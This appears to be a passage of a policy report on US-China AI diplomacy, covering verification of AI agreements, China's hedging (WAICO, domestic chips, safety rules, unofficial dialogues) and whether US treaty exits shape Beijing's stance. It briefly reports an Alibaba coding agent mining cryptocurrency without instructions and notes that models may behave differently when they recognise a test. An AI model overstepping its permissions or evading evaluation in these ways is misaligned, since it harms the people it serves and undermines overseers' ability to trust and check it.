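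The same rules would affect China and the United States differently because China has far less computing power, by one estimate a seventh as much. If both had to declare every data centre above a certain size, the United States would declare more facilities, but China might reveal more about its weak points. Cai and Dong do not say whether a fair exchange means identical duties or duties that burden each side about equally.

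Other experts are more concerned with timing and scale. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This would be a much smaller concession from Washington than lifting existing controls, yet the November rule went against this advice ten weeks later. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in each government, which could later grow into a fuller system for crises. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

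Chinese experts commonly prefer to start small. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of expert opinion by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, quotes an earlier article in which Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested joint or parallel exercises to rehearse AI emergencies. In a parallel exercise, each government can learn something without showing the other its systems. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan expected even less from the September summit. He said in the article carried by the Hindustan Times that the two sides might take steps on their own and share more information, but that a joint working group was unlikely without some accident or crisis.

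These proposals fit the step-by-step model, but they are not based on the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal or the Paris Agreement. Xiao's examples of mistrust are sanctions, accusations of copying American models and security scares on both sides. She blames both governments for the cycle of escalation.

### How to check an AI agreement

Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow checked on each other with satellites, seismic monitors and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants similar checks for AI. Before a model's release, outside parties would run tests that others can repeat. Afterwards, records that nobody can secretly alter would show which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove some facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine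 how it behaves.

Cai would limit such checks, saying that safety evaluation must not become a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". Dong's proposal fits this limit, since Dong also wants to keep weights and trade secrets hidden. Some Western plans are harder to reconcile with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical methods for verification did not yet exist and that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often take their place. Cai might accept inspections that only count chips, but would probably object to inspections that must determine what the chips are computing.

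Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua is less hopeful about the most sensitive subjects, writing in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that verification problems and a lasting lack of strategic trust complicate talks on AI and nuclear weapons, and that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. China's official record on verification is mixed. In its 2025 white paper, China asked the largest nuclear powers for verifiable cuts, but the space weapons treaty it proposed with Russia had no means of verification. No Chinese official cited here has explained how to verify an agreement on AI.

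Dong concedes that AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Developers update models quickly, outsiders cannot easily see how the models work, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A single certificate would soon be worthless, so Dong wants continuous, independent checks that the two countries design together.

According to the article in War on the Rocks, every additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, but protecting that information leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Neither side can take back what an inspection reveals. If the United States left an agreement after two years of inspections, China could close its data centres to inspectors the same day, but Washington would keep whatever it had learned there.

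## How China protects itself against a US exit

Small steps limit how much China stakes on an agreement at any one time. China also hedges outside the agreement, so that it can cooperate with the United States but would suffer little damage if the US withdrew. Several Chinese policies would have this effect. China has founded an international AI organisation without the United States, is building its own chip industry, writes its own safety rules and keeps up unofficial contacts with American experts.

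Almost any policy that makes China stronger or better connected would also reduce the harm from a US exit, so this benefit is weak evidence of why China adopted the policy. Better evidence includes the reasons officials give, when the policy began, and whether a government worried about broken promises would have designed it that way.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation is based. The Chinese Ministry of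 Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries also signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, not including the United States.

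Xinhua reported in July that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries through training, joint research and access to technology. These accounts mention no power to inspect laboratories or restrict dangerous models. Xinhua assured governments that joining would not unnecessarily limit their AI development or affect their cooperation with others.

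The same accounts do not mention how members can leave or amend the agreement, although the membership provisions may cover leaving. If the agreement has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention's strict default rules on withdrawal would apply.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The one-sentence decision attaches no reservation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify and that this showed its "firm commitment", Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian news site Vesti. China therefore has a binding AI treaty with dozens of countries but relies on separate statements with the United States. However, governments normally need a treaty to give a new organisation legal standing, and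 this one seems to require little of its members, so China's choice of a treaty here is a poor guide to what it would want from the United States.

A US exit would have little effect on WAICO. If a future US president joined and a successor left, China would still host the organisation and the other members could carry on. However, WAICO could not replace what the United States would contribute to an agreement on AI safety. If the United States stopped warning China about dangerous incidents at American laboratories, members such as Togo and Laos could not provide those warnings instead. WAICO protects China's influence over standards and its access to foreign markets, but gives China little protection from the risks of American AI.

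Chinese officials also do not present the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as protection against a US exit. In June 2026, according to CGTN, they described it as a way to practise multilateralism and to answer developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds that China welcomed all parties to join. A November commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* justified the quick ratification by saying that AI governance was fragmented, lagged behind the technology and gave developing countries too little say. None of these texts mentions US withdrawals.

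The timing suggests that distrust of the United States may have been a motive, but only weakly. China proposed WAICO six months after Donald Trump ordered the second exit from the Paris Agreement, but more than five months before he ordered the exit from 66 international bodies. The desire for influence is a simpler explanation. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind. An organisation built to win over such countries would look much like WAICO whether or not the United States was reliable.

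### The United Nations and other forums

China says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, yet it created WAICO outside the UN. Officials reconcile the two by saying the new organisation will support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing in Shanghai.

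A UN process offers some of the same protection. When one country leaves, the others can continue, as they have in the climate talks, though a US exit costs such bodies money. Developing countries also hold most of the seats in the General Assembly, and China has courted them on AI. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. TNW reported that at a UN dialogue on AI two years later, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China offered its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

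Beijing already favoured the UN before Trump's second term, in Xi Jinping's initiative of October 2023. China can count on many votes there, so it has good reason to favour the UN whether or not it expects Washington to withdraw.

China also works through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a political and security grouping whose members include Russia, India and several Central Asian states. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that members have agreed to promote AI investment through their banks and to coordinate rules and technical standards. They also endorsed "reciprocity in global AI governance", but that passage does not specify which steps would have to be reciprocated.

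### Chips as insurance

A country that depends on American chips can lose access to them whenever US policy changes. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export rules, and in July it agreed to allow them again. It later permitted sales of the more powerful H200. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years could not rely on any of these decisions lasting.

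US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there was a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as the country tries to build its own chips and supporting technology, according to AsiaOne. He guessed that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in reporting weak demand, because it makes the administration's decision to license the H200 look harmless. Orders may also be low because Chinese firms could rent computing power in foreign data centres until the Commerce Department restricted this on 16 November. If orders rise after that rule, renting was probably part of the explanation.

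For chips, unlike for WAICO, an official statement links self-reliance to other countries' conduct. In September 2018, during the first trade war, Xi told workers at a machinery plant in north-eastern China that advanced technology was becoming harder to obtain abroad, and that rising unilateralism and protectionism were forcing China to rely on itself. He did not name the United States, but most listeners would have understood that he meant it. His complaint was about access to technology, and he did not mention the Iran nuclear deal, which Washington had left four months earlier.

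In April 2016, before Trump's election, Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. The three exits therefore cannot have started the push for domestic chips, though later US restrictions made it more urgent.

The way China pursues independence also suggests more than one motive. Chinese regulators have discouraged purchases from Nvidia, whereas a government that feared only a sudden cut-off could stockpile H200s while they were for sale. Discouraging purchases leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power now, but it gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers and makes engineers write software for Chinese hardware. Industrial policy explains this choice well, and so does a longer-term fear of dependence, because a company that has built all its software around Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch after a cut-off.

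### Safety rules at home

China's rules for its own AI companies do not depend on American promises and would stay in force if the United States left every agreement it had signed. China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A government-backed safety framework, updated the same month, also covers the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

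China's AI rules serve a largely domestic purpose. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which has nothing to do with US reliability. China has also had its own AI accidents. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that one of Alibaba's coding agents mined cryptocurrency without instructions. It also reports that in March 2026 the government warned of data leaks from a popular AI agent and banned state employees from using it.

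Some newer measures are aimed at foreign threats. In an essay of 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. Chen said China would expand its tools for assessing AI risks, deal with vulnerabilities and publish guidelines on preventing harm. He promised more cooperation with developing countries and did not mention the AI talks with the United States scheduled for a week later.

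Chen's policy is the closest of those described here to insurance against a broken AI agreement. A Chinese power company that has repaired a flaw in its software is safer whether or not Washington warns it of an attack. But Chen's essay described the United States as a source of danger and did not argue that American promises were worthless. A government that fully trusted those promises would still want to repair its software, since criminals could attack it too.

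Domestic rules protect China less well when the danger comes from the AI race itself. If Chinese laboratories slowed down alone, American ones could pull further ahead. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown on 12 September, Chinese state media denounced the call as a ploy to delay China's development, according to the same article. Amodei had also advocated tighter controls on China's access to chips. Most of China's unilateral measures have served its interests even if nobody else adopts them. But to accept a limit on its most advanced models that put it at a disadvantage, China would need to know what the United States was doing.

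### Unofficial talks

When a new US president takes office, thousands of political appointees leave, and the officials who negotiated with China may be among them. But professors and retired officials keep their contacts. Diplomats call unofficial meetings between such people "track two" dialogues.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, have already outlasted a change of US president. They began in Britain in October 2023 and met in Shanghai in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In 2026 Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, similarly told state media that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. The committee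 may not have got the idea from the dialogues, but new negotiators could build on this kind of common ground.

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China wants more of these unofficial dialogues. Participants said that the meetings build understanding and prepare for formal talks. That is a reason to expect official agreements, and it does not suggest that Beijing regards the dialogues mainly as a fallback. American officials allege that China sends spies to the meetings. If they are right, Beijing would also value the meetings for information, whatever it thought of US commitments.

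Unofficial talks could also make up for a weakness in official ones. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier government dialogue on AI, called China's approach to diplomacy "heavily 'scripted'" and unsuited to such a new subject. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so Americans have trouble knowing whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party may be ready to set up a "leading group" to coordinate AI policy. Until it does, a Chinese professor who knows the agencies may be a useful guide, though experts who talk to foreigners may also be repeating a script.

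These channels offer limited protection. A retired official cannot release secret information about a cyberattack or order a laboratory to report an accident. If the United States abandoned an incident agreement, the dialogues might help the two governments negotiate another, but they would not replace the warnings the old one had provided in the meantime.

### Does hedging make an agreement more likely?

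By the earlier arithmetic, hedging makes an agreement safer for China to sign. China had to be more than 75% confident in Washington to accept one large bargain, but if hedging cuts its possible loss from 30 to 10, that threshold falls to 50%. The resources needed to build chips or write domestic rules do not change this result if China would do these things anyway.

The opposing argument is that a country with good alternatives gains less from an agreement. If hedging also cuts China's gain from 10 to 3, the confidence it needs rises to 77%, slightly more than without protection.

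| Effect of hedging | Gain if the United States stays | Loss if it leaves | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Cuts the loss only | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Cuts both by half | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Cuts the loss to 10 and the gain to 3 | 3 | 10 | 77% |

Hedging makes China more willing to sign an agreement if it reduces the loss from a US exit by a larger share than it reduces the gain from the agreement. Better defences against cyberattacks probably do this for an agreement on incident warnings, because they limit the harm from a missing warning but leave warnings useful. Improving China's own chips has a different effect if the agreement's main attraction is access to American technology, because that access becomes less valuable as Chinese chips get better.

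Some evidence supports the hopeful view. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind, because it fears that the United States will use safety as a pretext to preserve its lead. Stronger Chinese models and chips would weaken that fear. Wu Riqiang similarly argues that a country can be more open about its nuclear weapons once it is confident that its arsenal would survive an attack.

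But China's hedges can make Washington less willing to sign an agreement. If China makes its own chips, the United States cannot use American sales records to estimate how many it has, so an agreement that limits computing power becomes harder to check. If WAICO's technical standards move away from Western ones, the two sides may find it harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. Bessent said before the September summit that he wanted to discuss how to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems".

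The United States is hedging too. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the US economy should "de-risk" from China without separating from it. In early October, about a week after the Washington summit set up a channel for AI incidents, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Officials in both countries could reasonably conclude that they should keep their protections against each other.

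Under an agreement to pause the training of more powerful models, China would want chips, power and engineers ready so that it could resume training within days of a US exit. This readiness would reduce what the United States could gain by quitting first, but it would look the same to an American inspector as preparation to break the pause. This problem would be worse under a pause than under any other kind of AI agreement.

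## Whether the US record explains China's positions

Chinese officials complain that the United States leaves agreements, but that may not be why they hold firm positions on arms control and AI. If it is, one would expect those positions to have changed after US withdrawals, Chinese experts to share the concern in private, and Beijing to ask Washington for stronger guarantees than it asks of other governments.

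China could also make the same complaints because it wants to avoid limits in fields where it is behind, because it distrusts American motives regardless of the treaty record, or because citing US withdrawals from treaties helps its argument. The table shows how these explanations differ.

| Explanation | When China's positions would change | What China would ask of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| US withdrawals | After each exit | Safeguards against another exit |
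| Avoiding limits where China is behind | As China catches up | Larger concessions from the stronger side, or more time |
| Distrust of US motives | When relations worsen, with or without an exit | Proof that Washington accepts China's rise |
| A talking point | Only the wording would change, to suit the moment | Nothing specific |

More than one of these can be true, since officials may believe their own talking points.

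### Did China's positions change after the exits?

China's AI policy is too new to show clearly whether the US record explains it. Xi Jinping announced China's first general proposal on AI governance in October 2023, years after the US left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, so there is no earlier position to compare it with. The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement allows a small test, because China published its AI action plan six months after Donald Trump ordered it. The plan kept China's earlier preference for the UN and added no safeguard against withdrawal. China's support for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons dates from 2016, before Trump took office, so his withdrawals cannot have caused it.

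Tong Zhao's lecture slides, *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (2024), cite Pentagon estimates that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and 500 in 2023. This growth looks like a response to the US exit from the INF Treaty because it followed the treaty's end in 2019.

However, Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the build-up to decisions that Xi made before Trump became president. In December 2012, shortly after becoming party leader, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word that previous leaders had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in December 2015 and told it to speed up its development in 2016.

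China also did not greatly expand its arsenal after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, although that exit threatened its small nuclear force. Zhao considers whether the current programmes might have begun as a delayed response, but says this would not explain why China suddenly started building three large missile silo fields at once, when it had previously introduced new weapons step by step.

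Zhao's own explanation is that Xi expected the United States to resist as China closed the gap in power, and wanted nuclear weapons to make Washington more accommodating. Relations then deteriorated, which seemed to prove Xi right. In March 2021 Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. The party's plan from the previous autumn had not used that word. Zhao lists the US exit from the INF Treaty among several military concerns, because it could bring American missiles closer to China's nuclear forces. This concern is about weapons and does not depend on whether the United States keeps its promises.

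Zhao has to infer Xi's motives from speeches, military texts and private conversations, and other experts think China is mainly responding to better American weapons. But he argues convincingly that if American weapons were the main cause, China would have had good reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, it said nothing about the silos at first and later denied any significant expansion. The same reasoning applies to the US exit from the INF Treaty, which China could easily have used as an excuse.

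### What Chinese experts fear in private

Chinese distrust of the United States does seem genuine. Zhao reports that, in private conversations, most Chinese foreign and security policy experts seemed to believe the United States was conducting illegal biological weapons research in Ukraine and elsewhere. They took American denials as further evidence that Washington had no credibility and despised international law. Zhao blames such beliefs on the gap between what people read in China and in the West. The United States would do little to correct them by staying in every treaty.

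Chinese officials also privately feared war and regime change. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned leaders that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. Later that year Beijing feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election, and the top US general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. A government with these fears would be wary of an agreement even if it expected the United States to stay in it for decades.

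Distrust may still affect the legal form China wants agreements to take. Zhao argues that doubts about the "character and integrity" of the United States make China more determined to seek stringent agreements, because looser ones require some trust. He writes that Chinese diplomats have become more inclined to insist on legally binding agreements and to reject codes of conduct and other soft rules, which they think the West can manipulate. Of the Chinese scholars cited here, Zhao comes closest to linking American trustworthiness to the form of an agreement. But he was writing about arms control and global security rules in general, and the distrust he describes is mostly of American intentions.

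Insisting on a binding treaty can also be a way to avoid an agreement. Zhao notes that this demand makes progress harder, and that multilateral talks let China rely on other countries to block agreements it dislikes. On AI, however, China has accepted several non-binding understandings with Washington.

Zhao also notes that although Beijing wants Washington to commit to a stable political relationship, an administration that agreed could not bind Congress or its successors. He asks how China would deal with this and whether it would want a legally binding text. China has not revealed its views, he writes, "probably because it has not yet clarified its own thoughts". He was writing six years after the United States left the Iran deal. If fear of another exit were driving Chinese policy, Beijing would probably have worked out an answer by then.

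### Does Beijing ask more of Washington than of others?

China makes some demands of the United States that it does not make of other countries. According to Zhao, senior Chinese officials have increasingly hinted that the two countries must discuss their political relationship before nuclear stability. These officials want Washington to respect China's "core interests", which include Communist Party rule, Taiwan and economic development. In September 2026 China also asked the United States to promise not to attack Iran again. These demands are about American hostility, and meeting them would not make it harder for a future president to leave an agreement.

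China's AI agreements are the opposite of what the withdrawal explanation predicts. China has a binding treaty with the members of its new AI organisation, most of which it has little reason to distrust, but only unsigned understandings with the United States. This comparison is imperfect, since the United States has shown no interest in a binding text. The space weapons treaty that China drafted with Russia is a better comparison, because it was meant for all countries and would have let the United States leave as easily as any other member.

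### What research finds about countries that leave treaties

Leaving a treaty does harm a country's later treaty-making with others, though the effect is fairly small. In *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt (2023) studied 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and identified 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave while the others stayed. He compared the remaining members with similar countries that had never belonged to the abandoned treaty, counting how many treaties each went on to ratify that the departing country had already joined.

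In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified about 8% fewer treaties with the country that had left. In Schmidt's example of a typical treaty with about 25 members, they made 339 such ratifications over the seven years instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt concludes that governments respond mainly to promises broken to them and much less to a country's general reputation.

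The effect was larger when a major power left, and it persisted after the departing country changed leaders. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, while exits from environmental and human rights treaties mostly affected their own field. If this pattern holds for China, the Paris exits should have done little damage to the prospects for AI cooperation. The INF exit should have done no damage through broken trust, because China was never a party to the treaty. The Iran exit should matter most, because China was a participant and its companies lost business.

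Chinese statements fit this only partly. China's harshest words about US credibility came in the Iran case. But the foreign ministry "firmly" opposed the INF exit in 2019 and only expressed concern about the second Paris exit, even though China belonged to the Paris Agreement and not to the INF Treaty. The prospect of new US missiles near China is a simpler explanation for that difference.

Schmidt's results may not apply to an agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing. His data end in 2010, before any of Trump's exits, and only nine of his 222 cases involved security treaties. He also left out bilateral treaties, because the records often do not show which side ended them. Even if his results do apply, an 8% reduction across many countries would be too small to detect in the few agreements that China and the United States have made with each other.

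His main case study shows that a rival may see a state's exit from an agreement as an opportunity. When France ended its participation in a NATO agreement on stationing forces in 1966, its allies were angry, but the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. The Soviet Union did not seem worried that France was unreliable. China has likewise used American exits to present itself as the dependable power, but it would also have to rely on an American promise about AI.

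### The dispute over reputation

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a government's past conduct affects how others treat it. Most of this debate concerns resolve, meaning a country's willingness to risk war. Jonathan Mercer argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute the retreat to circumstances rather than the adversary's character. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used their opponents' earlier retreats to predict their behaviour. Instead, these leaders considered the opponent's power and its interests in the dispute at hand.

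*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) tested whether countries that give way face more challenges, using data on 2,332 military disputes and threats between 1816 and 2001. A country that had given way without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given way for ten years, even after accounting for how many disputes each country had been in. Countries outside the original dispute also reacted, but less strongly. The effect persisted after a change of leader.

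They also think Press looked for evidence at the wrong time. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's past conduct to judge its interests, so they don't need to mention it. In 1982, before the invasion of the Falkland Islands, Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for them. A historian who studied only the crisis would miss that reasoning.

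If they are right, the absence of Chinese statements linking the exits to AI is weaker evidence than it seems. A Chinese negotiator who thinks the United States keeps only the agreements that suit it may have formed that view partly because the US left the Iran deal, without citing it. But Chinese strategists held similar views before Trump's exits, so the exits may only have reinforced those views.

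The sceptics also have a point that reputation depends on context. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, backing down in a territorial dispute made new territorial challenges more than 15 times as likely, while backing down over something else had a much smaller and less certain effect. If reputations for keeping promises are equally specific, Beijing would learn more about US reliability on an AI agreement from broken understandings about chips than from the Paris exits. Some evidence also suggests that a reputation for reliability matters. According to research reported in War on the Rocks, countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms.

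### What the Chinese public thinks

Surveys show that most Chinese people have a poor opinion of the United States. In a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in the spring of 2025, 83% said that the United States was not a friend of China (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*). The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University surveyed 2,000 people online later that year. In its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 79% thought that the United States was trying to contain China, and 15% thought that it wanted to cooperate for common prosperity.

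These surveys asked about friendship, threats and motives, and their published results do not show whether people expect Washington to keep its agreements. An older survey, taken before the 2020 US election, came a little closer. In it, 76% of Chinese respondents said the United States gave little or no consideration to China's interests in its foreign policy, according to Rice University's *Study: Chinese public's opinion of US plummeted during Trump presidency*. But a country can keep its agreements even if it gives no weight to the other side's interests when it makes foreign policy.

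Public opinion also responds quickly to events. The telephone survey was under way when the two governments announced their tariff truce in Geneva on 12 May 2025. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The people surveyed before and after the announcement were different, so chance may explain part of the change. Still, if the public had concluded from the US withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement that American promises were worthless, a 90-day truce would have given people little reason to view the United States more warmly.

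The improvement did not last in every survey. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* found that the share of people who saw the United States as a threat to China's security rose from 61% in the summer of 2025 to 73% in the following autumn and winter. Yet in the later survey, 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71% thought they did in global security.

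American conduct can reduce Chinese public support for cooperation on technology. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found in experiments that US trade barriers reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade, and parallel experiments found the same for technology cooperation. This was partly because participants wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than ordinary surveys, but they tested trade barriers, not treaty exits.

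The public's wish for equal treatment seems to come mainly from pride in China's position. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that Nick Zeller, who co-wrote the Carter Center survey, told an audience in March 2026 that Chinese people "understand themselves to be living in a G2 world" and expect the United States to accept this. Chinese leaders might therefore insist on equal terms for an AI agreement even if the United States had never left a treaty.

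None of this shows what the leadership thinks. People in China learn about other countries mostly through state-controlled media, and respondents may give safe answers. In the CISS survey, people who first read negative news about US–China trade gave the United States 35 points out of 100, compared with 48 for those who read positive news. Because the Chinese government can influence public opinion this easily, it is not simply following that opinion.

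### China's own broken promises

American critics say China has no standing to complain. Defense One's *China’s Credibility Problem* (2019) accuses Beijing of breaking its promises on trade, hacking, the South China Sea and Hong Kong's autonomy.

The trade complaint is about the commitments China made when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. According to the article, both the Obama and Trump administrations found that China had not kept important promises, including those on subsidies, state-owned companies and intellectual property. The Chinese government replied in a June 2018 white paper that it had fulfilled its commitments.

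Two of the other charges concern promises that Xi made beside Barack Obama at the White House in September 2015. Xi said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property. Within months, private security firms reported that hackers backed by Beijing were violating this pledge, and senior officials of the US National Security Agency later agreed. China denies sponsoring such theft. Xi also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the artificial islands it had built in the South China Sea. China later placed missiles there, which it describes as defensive.

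The second promise is worded much like the American one on arms sales to Taiwan in the 1982 communiqué. In both cases, one government stated an intention that the other treated as a promise, and no agreed text defined a breach. The September 2026 statements on AI have the same weakness.

In 2016 an international tribunal rejected much of China's claim in the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China refused to take part and called the ruling void, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dispute was really about sovereignty. The tribunal had considered that objection and ruled that it could hear most of the case. China stayed in the convention while rejecting a ruling that the convention makes binding.

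Defense One notes that Chinese officials often answer such accusations by pointing to the US exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement. This supports the view that they use the exits partly as a talking point. The foreign ministry replied similarly in 2021, when a US official criticised China's climate policy. The reply may be fair, but it does not show that China kept its own promises.

The two records also differ in that the United States left its agreements openly, while critics accuse China of staying in agreements and not complying. Schmidt points out that a country that leaves instead of cheating may be signalling that it respects the rules. For an AI agreement, hidden cheating could be worse than an open exit. Zhao writes that doubts about Chinese compliance lead some American experts to demand strict verification, which China has long considered intrusive. American distrust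 of China may therefore shape an AI agreement as much as Chinese distrust of the United States does.

### Why China kept making deals with Trump

Trump ordered all the US withdrawals that Chinese officials complain about most, yet China kept agreeing to trade truces and AI talks with him in 2025 and 2026. It did so despite new US withdrawals and the attack on Iran in February 2026. Xi received Trump in Beijing less than three months after the attack.

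This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that the US record makes Beijing unwilling to deal with Washington. A weaker version could still be true, in which China makes agreements with a partner it distrusts but keeps them short and easy to reverse, like the trade truces. China also had urgent reasons to accept those truces, since refusing would have left very high American tariffs in place.

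Joe Biden's presidency is a rough test of whether Chinese caution was mainly a response to Trump. If it was, China should have sought firmer agreements with Biden, who rejoined the Paris Agreement and extended New START. But neither the AI talks nor the understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024 produced a signed text. China may have expected Trump to return, or Biden's officials may not have wanted anything firmer.

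The best test of the argument would be a US offer of a long-term, binding agreement on AI with limits that China otherwise found acceptable. If China refused because a later president could withdraw, or asked for a guarantee against withdrawal, the US record would clearly matter. There is no public sign that Washington has made such an offer.
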